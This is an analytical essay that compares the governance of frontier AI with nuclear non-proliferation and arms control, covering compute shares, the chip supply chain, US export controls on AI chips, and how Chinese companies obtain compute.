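# Controlling Frontier AI Compared with Nuclear Arms Control

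## What nuclear control consists of and what frontier AI is made of

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Many people have proposed governing these models in the way nuclear weapons are governed. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and his colleagues suggested an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world. Other writers have drawn on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

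*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. A common objection to this approach is that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Critics also point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. To show this, each part of nuclear control has to be compared with AI separately. There are at least six parts, which governments added at different times and for different reasons, and some have worked much better than others.

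### Non-proliferation and arms control

The parts of nuclear control serve two aims, non-proliferation and arms control. Non-proliferation means preventing more states or groups from acquiring a capability that some already have. Arms control means agreed limits on, or rules for, capabilities that the parties already have. States that possess a technology can achieve much of non-proliferation without anyone's consent, by refusing to sell it. Arms control involves rivals who could each build more, so it requires their agreement and usually some verification, which means methods for checking that the other party keeps the agreement.

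Rivals can agree on non-proliferation well before they agree on arms control. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them, jointly sponsored a treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They did not agree to limit their own forces until four years later.

### The working parts

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share, usually to about 90 per cent for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel. Both routes require large installations and years of work, even though a bomb needs little material. The IAEA assumes 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb.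 The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts the world's stocks in 2025 at 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, and points out that every state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce such material. Fissile material is scarce outside the nuclear-armed states partly because it is physically difficult to produce and partly because governments have worked to keep it scarce.

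Nuclear control relies heavily on supplier controls, which are restrictions by producing states on exporting the materials or equipment a capability needs. The main club of suppliers, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, was formed after India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Such controls don't require the buyer's agreement, but every important seller has to take part. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network that the suppliers' rules failed to stop.

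The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 added a legal rule to the physical obstacles. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

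The IAEA checks the renunciation through safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The treaty requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, which explains why so little of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium is monitored. According to SIPRI's figures, only about 170 of some 1,800 tonnes are under safeguards or other monitoring. The rest belongs to the nuclear-armed states.

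Crisis channels let governments explain themselves quickly when a missile test or an accident might look like an attack, but they do not impose any limits. The first was the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963. The United States and Russia also keep nuclear risk reduction centres open around the clock. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, American officials used the link between these centres on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that the US alert was not aimed at Russia. China has very few such agreements with Washington, though it voluntarily gave notice of the missiles it test-fired into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

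Finally, there are the limits that Washington and Moscow placed on their own arsenals. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement that helped to prepare the ground for the treaties of 1987 and 1991, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The principal agreements were these:

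| Agreement | Signed | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers; a companion treaty restricted missile defences | The freeze ran out in 1977; the United States left the companion treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
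| START I | 1991 | Cut each side to 6,000 long-range warheads, by the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | Held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired in February 2026 |

All of them counted missiles, launchers or bombers, which are large objects and hard to hide.

### The treaties in late 2026

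In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he could imagine 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. Four countries had the bomb at the time. Today nine have it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The gap between Kennedy's number and today's count is the best evidence that non-proliferation works, but it is not proof. Kennedy was giving a warning and had no method behind his number, and several countries that could have built a bomb had less need for one because the United States had promised to protect them.

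That record is now under strain. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked nuclear facilities in Iran in the name of non-proliferation. SIPRI judges that the attacks undermined that cause because they ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring of Iranian facilities. It also finds that American promises to defend allies are losing credibility. In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. States still expressed general support for the treaty, but they disagreed over Iran's programme and the conflict in the Middle East. Do Hung Viet, who presided, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

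Arms control is in worse condition. New START had been failing for years before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russian President Vladimir Putin suspended his country's participation in February 2023, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). That left the two largest arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. US President Donald Trump called the idea "good", but his government did not respond, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the agency's reporting by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg.

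American and Russian officials agreed in February that talks should start soon and met in Geneva later that month, but little followed. By September, Kimball (2026) was complaining in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

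Past experience gives reason to expect little from the promise. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council issued the same sentence in January 2022, and their nuclear dialogue has run since 2010 without measurable results in arms control, as the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* notes. The site also reports that Putin renewed his New START offer around the Shenzhen meeting and that Trump rejected it. The Korea Times' report doesn't mention this exchange, so the claim should be treated with some caution.

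The chief obstacle to a wider treaty is China. The United States wants China included in any new agreement, but China refuses to discuss weapon numbers. In August 2025, its Foreign Ministry called the proposal to include it in talks "neither reasonable nor realistic" (statement reproduced in TRT World, *Beijing rejects Trump’s call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*). Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, China had again ruled out discussing the subject (Chatham House, *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal*, 2026). It gave much the same answer in October (UA.News, *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*).

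China's stated reason is that its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that China has 620 warheads, against usable stockpiles of 3,700 in the United States and 4,400 in Russia, so a freeze at present levels would hold China to about a sixth of the American figure. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of today's American or Russian stockpile.

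Portal Obronny adds a second reason, which a more generous offer would not remove. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so its fairly small force has to survive an attack before it can retaliate. Secrecy helps it survive, and if China exchanged data, an enemy would know where to aim.

The European Council on Foreign Relations is more hopeful. It cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay under New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. Beijing might therefore accept a voluntary promise by all three countries to respect that ceiling. The two views are compatible, because China would give up much less by accepting a ceiling above its present forces than by accepting a freeze or inspections.

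### What goes into a frontier model, and what comes out

A company needs specialised chips, data, algorithms and skilled people to train a frontier model. The chips perform vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and many thousands of them work together in a data centre. The data are mostly text, computer code and images, some collected from the internet and some created for training. The algorithms are the mathematical design of the model and the procedures for training it. The people know how to make such a large training run succeed, and much of what they know is not written down.

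A model is trained by repeated correction. It starts as a very long list of random numbers. A program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model computes a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward correct solutions to problems and useful answers to requests. The final numbers are called the weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model.

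Developers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The general word for the processing power that training and running a model consume is compute. A rule of thumb for the prediction stage is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published its dimensions, although newer models have long since overtaken it. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the Nvidia chips that Meta used manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, so a single chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Sixteen thousand of them, the most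 that Meta used at once, could do it in about ten weeks. The finished weights, at two bytes each, take up some 810 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

The only inputs that are physical goods are the chips and the buildings, power supply and cooling around them, and customs officers can stop chips at a border. People can change employers or emigrate, and their knowledge goes with them. Data and algorithms are information, and so are the weights. The AI non-proliferation proposals that Hatz reviews therefore concentrate on the supply chain for advanced chips and treat it as the analogue of fissile material.

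Advanced chips resemble fissile material in that both are very hard to make and a government can count them. But fissile material is part of the bomb itself, so a second bomb takes as much of it as the first, and a state without any cannot have a bomb. Chips stay in the data centre after training, while the trained model's weights can be moved anywhere. In this respect, a chip is more like a centrifuge in an enrichment plant than like the enriched uranium that comes out of it. The weights have no nuclear equivalent, because their owner or a thief can copy them for almost nothing.

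Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and no government can recall the copies. Whoever downloads a model can also remove much of the protection against misuse that the developer added through training and filters. Even when weights stay secret, other developers can reproduce some of the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

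Restricting access to chips still limits how much a country can use a model, because running one also takes compute. A single conversation needs little, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies for research at once needs a great deal. A country with stolen weights and few chips could run the model only on a small scale, which might be enough for one dangerous task but far too little to transform an economy or an army.

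### Two questions, and the lead

The comparison comes down to whether governments can limit the spread of frontier capability beyond those who have it now, and whether two rivals who both have it can bind each other. For nuclear weapons, the answer to the first question is a qualified yes. On the second, Washington and Moscow bound each other, with interruptions, from 1972 until 2026, but do not now. For AI, the two answers could differ. Two governments might agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, and still be unable to stop anyone from obtaining older models.

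Both questions depend on the lead, the time between one country reaching a level of AI capability and another reaching it. For non-proliferation, the lead limits what denial can achieve. If a rival will reach the same level in two years whatever the leader does, withholding chips or weights can keep the capability from that rival for at most two years. If the rival's companies then publish their weights, the rest of the world gets the capability the same day.

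In arms control, the country ahead fears that a pause will give away its advantage, while the country behind fears that a limit will make its inferiority permanent. Asking for nuclear talks in August 2025, Trump said, "China is way behind, but they'll catch us in five years." That gives Washington a good reason to want limits soon and Beijing an equally good reason to wait, and TRT World's report of the Chinese reply supports this. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly conclude from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, that a rival will not think a plan fair if it locks in the other side's advantage.

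A small lead may make a treaty easier to sign, but it may also make going without one more dangerous. Equal rivals may find equal limits easier to accept, yet Hatz also describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

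## How few states and companies hold frontier AI

In June 2026, companies from only three countries had built the twenty most capable language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines several tests. American companies built ten, Chinese companies nine and Mistral of France one, according to El Periódico's *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* (2026). The American builders included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. The Chinese builders included Alibaba and Xiaomi, two large corporations with other businesses, and smaller firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so by this count frontier AI has reached fewer countries, but more than a dozen private companies own it.

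Even this list overstates how many companies hold frontier AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by several months or more. The companies also differ greatly in spending and revenue. Chan contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft then planned to spend in 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch, a research institute that collects data on AI models and hardware, is also the source of most of the figures for national shares of compute.

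### Shares of the world's AI compute

Press reports often say that the United States and China control 90 per cent of the world's computing power. El Periódico used the figure in June and GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* in September, both without attribution. Taken literally, "computing power" would include every laptop and office server, which is surely not the intended meaning.

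The newspapers' figure of 90 per cent most likely comes from a dataset of GPU clusters that Epoch AI maintains. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip, and a cluster is a large group of them wired together. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the clusters' total performance and China had 15 per cent, or about 90 per cent together. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives the same split and cites Epoch, but calls it "global frontier AI compute". The matching totals don't prove that the newspapers relied on this dataset, but Epoch's later counts fit less well because they give totals nearer 80 per cent.

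If that is the source, the figures don't show who controls the computing power or how much of it is used for frontier AI. The dataset records where clusters are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that introduced it, points out that customers can use many of them remotely. Servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia therefore count as Malaysian. The clusters also do all kinds of AI work, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. The Chinese share may also be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

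Other counts use different definitions. Epoch's import data combine customs records with domestic production figures to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* assigns chips to the companies that own them, regardless of location, and excludes smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also takes the Chinese share from the ownership data, but measures it in gigawatts of electrical power.

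| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of chips delivered or made at home since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of chips owned, end of 2025 | at least 71% (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI for the US, Epoch AI for China |
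| Power draw of chips owned | not given | about 11% | Europe 2031 |

Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's import figures, reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of their computing power. Chinese-made chips also need more electricity for the same work, which probably explains much of China's higher share in gigawatts. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, and adding them would raise an ownership share of 5 per cent to about 7.5. The American share of new deliveries was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill.

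The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. This estimate is often quoted as a comparison of the two countries, including by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk. In the table, the ratio of American to Chinese compute is about 5 to 1 by location and 7 to 1 by deliveries. By ownership, it is at least 14 to 1, or somewhere near 10 to 1 if smuggled chips are included.

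IFP's ratio better indicates what each side's developers can train, and it is an input to estimates of the American lead. The national ratios are more useful for judging how widely each country could run AI in its economy or armed forces.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Its chips provided over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips, and Google and Amazon have designed them for their own data centres.

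The four American designers send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. A fabrication plant builds up a circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material beneath. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

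Each AI chip also contains high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy and is the chip's most expensive component. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of this memory. TSMC then joins it to the processor. Epoch thinks memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

One company therefore controls EUV lithography, one comes close to controlling fabrication, and three control memory. Most of these companies are outside both the United States and China. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling chips, but it needs the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to help keep China from getting the means to make them. These four governments are still a small group compared with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members.

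China has built a separate supply chain because the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of EUV machines to it since 2019. Chinese plants use older machines whose light has a longer wavelength and can't print the finest lines in one exposure. The plants split each layer's pattern over several exposures, which takes longer, and each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the last. Many chips fail as a result, so each working chip costs more.

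Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these two advantages would put Huawei's output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's, unless Huawei obtained foreign memory.

Forecasts further ahead are less certain. Chan reports that Chinese plants aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype EUV machine, although he thinks commercial use is probably years away. He concludes that export controls can slow China but are unlikely to stop it in the long run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly argues that governments have less and less time to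 take advantage of how few companies make the chips.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Only about a dozen states have plants that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel abroad. Even fewer states can make advanced AI chips, but finished chips are ordinary commercial goods. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022.

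Inspectors could tolerate much larger errors with chips than with plutonium. The IAEA assumes a bomb takes eight kilograms of plutonium, about one part in 70,000 of the world's separated stock. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and 100,000 would be one in 200 of all those shipped. An inspectorate could lose track of several thousand chips without missing a project of that size. But it would have to keep up with a fast-growing stock. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

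A single chip is also easier to hide. It emits no radiation and looks like other electronics, and 80,000 Hours describes smugglers who replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A hundred thousand chips in one place are harder to hide, because they draw about 1,000 watts each, or at least 100 megawatts in total, and need cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known about Huawei's chips. None of this evidence shows what the chips are computing. Ansari notes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

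Civilian use complicates control of chips more than control of nuclear material. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, so inspectors who find weapons-grade uranium at a civilian site have good reason to investigate. Chips have no corresponding threshold, since those that train a frontier model can also run customer-service chatbots or detect credit-card fraud. Even video-game hardware can be used for AI. Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for that purpose in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

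Chips age much faster than fissile material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million, so material from the 1950s can still go into a bomb. For leading AI chips, Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. An embargo on new chips therefore starts to hinder frontier training within a few years, and a secret hoard soon loses much of its value. Old chips can still run existing models or train smaller ones, though.

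A chip can be reused after training a model, unlike the material in a bomb. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips of the type used for Llama 3.1 405B could complete its training run in about 11 days, or about 33 times a year. A cap on chips therefore limits how much training a country can do in a given time, but not how many models it can accumulate.

### Compute as the governable input, and its main weakness

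Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known argument for concentrating on compute. They cite the small number of companies in the supply chain and three properties of compute that Ansari also lists. Compute is detectable because large training runs need big installations and a lot of power, excludable because a government can deny someone chips, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and FLOP. Data and algorithms are less detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

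Legislators have already used the third property. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's developer.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute by improving model designs, data and training methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

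If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a run that once took C₀ takes

C = C₀ / gᵗ

Training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about ten weeks on 16,000 chips. With g = 3, the compute needed to match it would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. After two years, a developer would need a ninth of the original compute, or about 1,800 of the same chips for ten weeks. After five years, it would need 1/243 of the compute, or 66 chips for ten weeks. These figures assume that chips don't improve. Epoch finds that the performance of a single chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and five years of growth at that rate would reduce the 66 chips to about six.

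The result depends heavily on the rate, which nobody knows precisely. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the factor had reached about 4 a year. After five years, a developer would need about 1,200 chips at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. Ho and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

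Nuclear weapons have become easier to design since 1945, but physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a weapon, and no design improvement has reduced the amount needed by close to a factor of 243. This is the most serious difference between the two technologies for anyone hoping to control them by controlling their materials.

The frontier also advances, however, because the companies with the most compute use the same improvements to train better models. Ansari reports that the compute in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. Restricting chips can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier for as long as the restrictions work, but it can keep any particular capability from that rival for only a few years, and perhaps less if the rival can study what the leader has done. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs followed within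 months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

### Just outside the two

Countries other than the United States and China have made far fewer notable AI models. Stanford's AI Index counted 50 American models in 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. El Periódico, citing the same report, gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models, which is almost the same ratio. Poleg added up the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

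Mistral is the only European company in the top twenty. South Korea has its own models and a strong position in the supply chain, with two of the three memory makers and TSMC's main competitor, Samsung. Japan was once a leading supercomputing power but now has only a marginal share of AI clusters, and its government is backing domestic models and data centres. The Gulf states matter mainly for their money. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited them, along with India, Brazil and Canada, to pool computing power and investment to depend less on the United States and China, according to GZERO Media. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and all other countries except the United States and China about 11 per cent.

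These figures don't measure how many months behind the outsiders are, and the best-known estimates of the lead compare only the United States and China. But the falling amount of computing power needed to train a model of a given ability suggests a rough limit on the gap. If that amount falls by a factor of three each year, then in 2026 it takes about 1,800 chips to match Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the frontier in mid-2024, using the same type of chip it was trained on. France, South Korea, Japan and the richer Gulf states can afford that many, so a shortage of chips alone should not keep any of them much more than two years behind.

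## Controlling the supply of AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions resemble the export rules that nuclear suppliers have coordinated for about fifty years, though some buyers have evaded those rules.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Khan network

The NPT obliges exporters to require safeguards when they sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons, but it doesn't list the equipment. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, brought exporters together to write the list, which became known as a trigger list because selling any item on it triggers the safeguards requirement. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, the list left out technology, such as designs and know-how, and France, a major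 exporter, had refused to sign the NPT.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven suppliers met in London to agree on stricter standards, as the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* recounts. This time France took part, and so did the Soviet Union. Their guidelines added technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and they restricted buyers' transfers of goods to third countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group also has guidelines for dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. Participation is voluntary, so each of the 48 governments must enforce the guidelines through its own laws.

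A. Q. Khan's network got round these rules by ordering centrifuges in pieces. Dawn reported that it chose a workshop for each type of component based on the materials and machines needed. The best-known workshop belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, which contracted to make thousands of aluminium parts of 14 types for Libya. Scomi was in Malaysia, a country outside the group. According to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, Khan's deputy, Buhary Sayed Abu Tahir, arranged the work and ran a front company in Dubai called SMB Computers. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a German-owned ship to an Italian port and found five containers of the parts on it. Libya had been receiving centrifuges and components since 1997.

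Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not guarantee that a state would stop suppliers on its territory from helping A.Q. Khan's network. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) attribute the network's long success to weak export controls and to the suppliers it recruited, some of them in member states.

### How the chip rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. A powerful chip needs one if it is going to China, Macau or one of 23 other countries under an American arms embargo, or if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. BIS therefore treats the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. It also claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because their design or manufacture depends on American technology.

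BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them, and reviews others case by case.

Its main measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 990 by the operation length of 16 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Chips can do more operations a second when the operations are shorter and less precise, so multiplying by the length makes figures for different lengths comparable.

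The rules of October 2022 covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections but nearly the same processing speed. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and began to consider performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is high enough. Without this rule, a designer could divide one large processor into several small ones and sell them all without a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement to about 43 countries to make it harder to send chips to China indirectly.

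Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It had a TPP of about 2,400 and very fast memory, which made it more useful for running models than for training them. Because each threshold was fixed, Nvidia could design a chip to stay within it.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the list. It wanted to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide, divided countries into tiers and controlled exports of some advanced models' weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, which also removed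 the control on weights.

### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, and applications to export it to China are still subject to a presumption of denial.

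The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. Its shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely.

A Chinese company can obtain the chips by accepting conditions, as a buyer can with most items on the nuclear trigger list. But the conditions are much weaker than IAEA safeguards. A laboratory checks the chips before they leave the United States, whereas IAEA inspectors keep visiting the buyer's plant for years.

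Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the H200 in order to protect its own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours.

### How Chinese companies get compute anyway

Chinese companies also smuggle American chips, rent them abroad and buy Chinese ones. The estimate for renting comes from the Institute for Progress, as reported in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

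| Source of compute | Estimated size | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled American chips | Roughly a third of China's compute | Epoch AI |
| American chips rented abroad | A quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, a third by the end of 2027 | Institute for Progress, in Singh |
| Chinese-made chips | At most about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 | What remains after the two-thirds that 80,000 Hours assigns to American chips |

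These shares can't be added because they refer to different dates and possibly different totals. The forecasts also predate any effect of the rules BIS introduced in November 2026.

Smuggling is the hardest of the three to measure, since analysts have to infer it from trade records and court cases. If the Stanford figure for the world total is right, Epoch's estimate implies about 400,000 smuggled chips, in H100 equivalents. A ring that American prosecutors broke up in 2025 had dealt in at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. That is enough to buy about 4,700 H100s at their launch price, about 1 per cent of the estimated total. The US government has charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, so prosecutors have seen more of the trade than this one case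 suggests.

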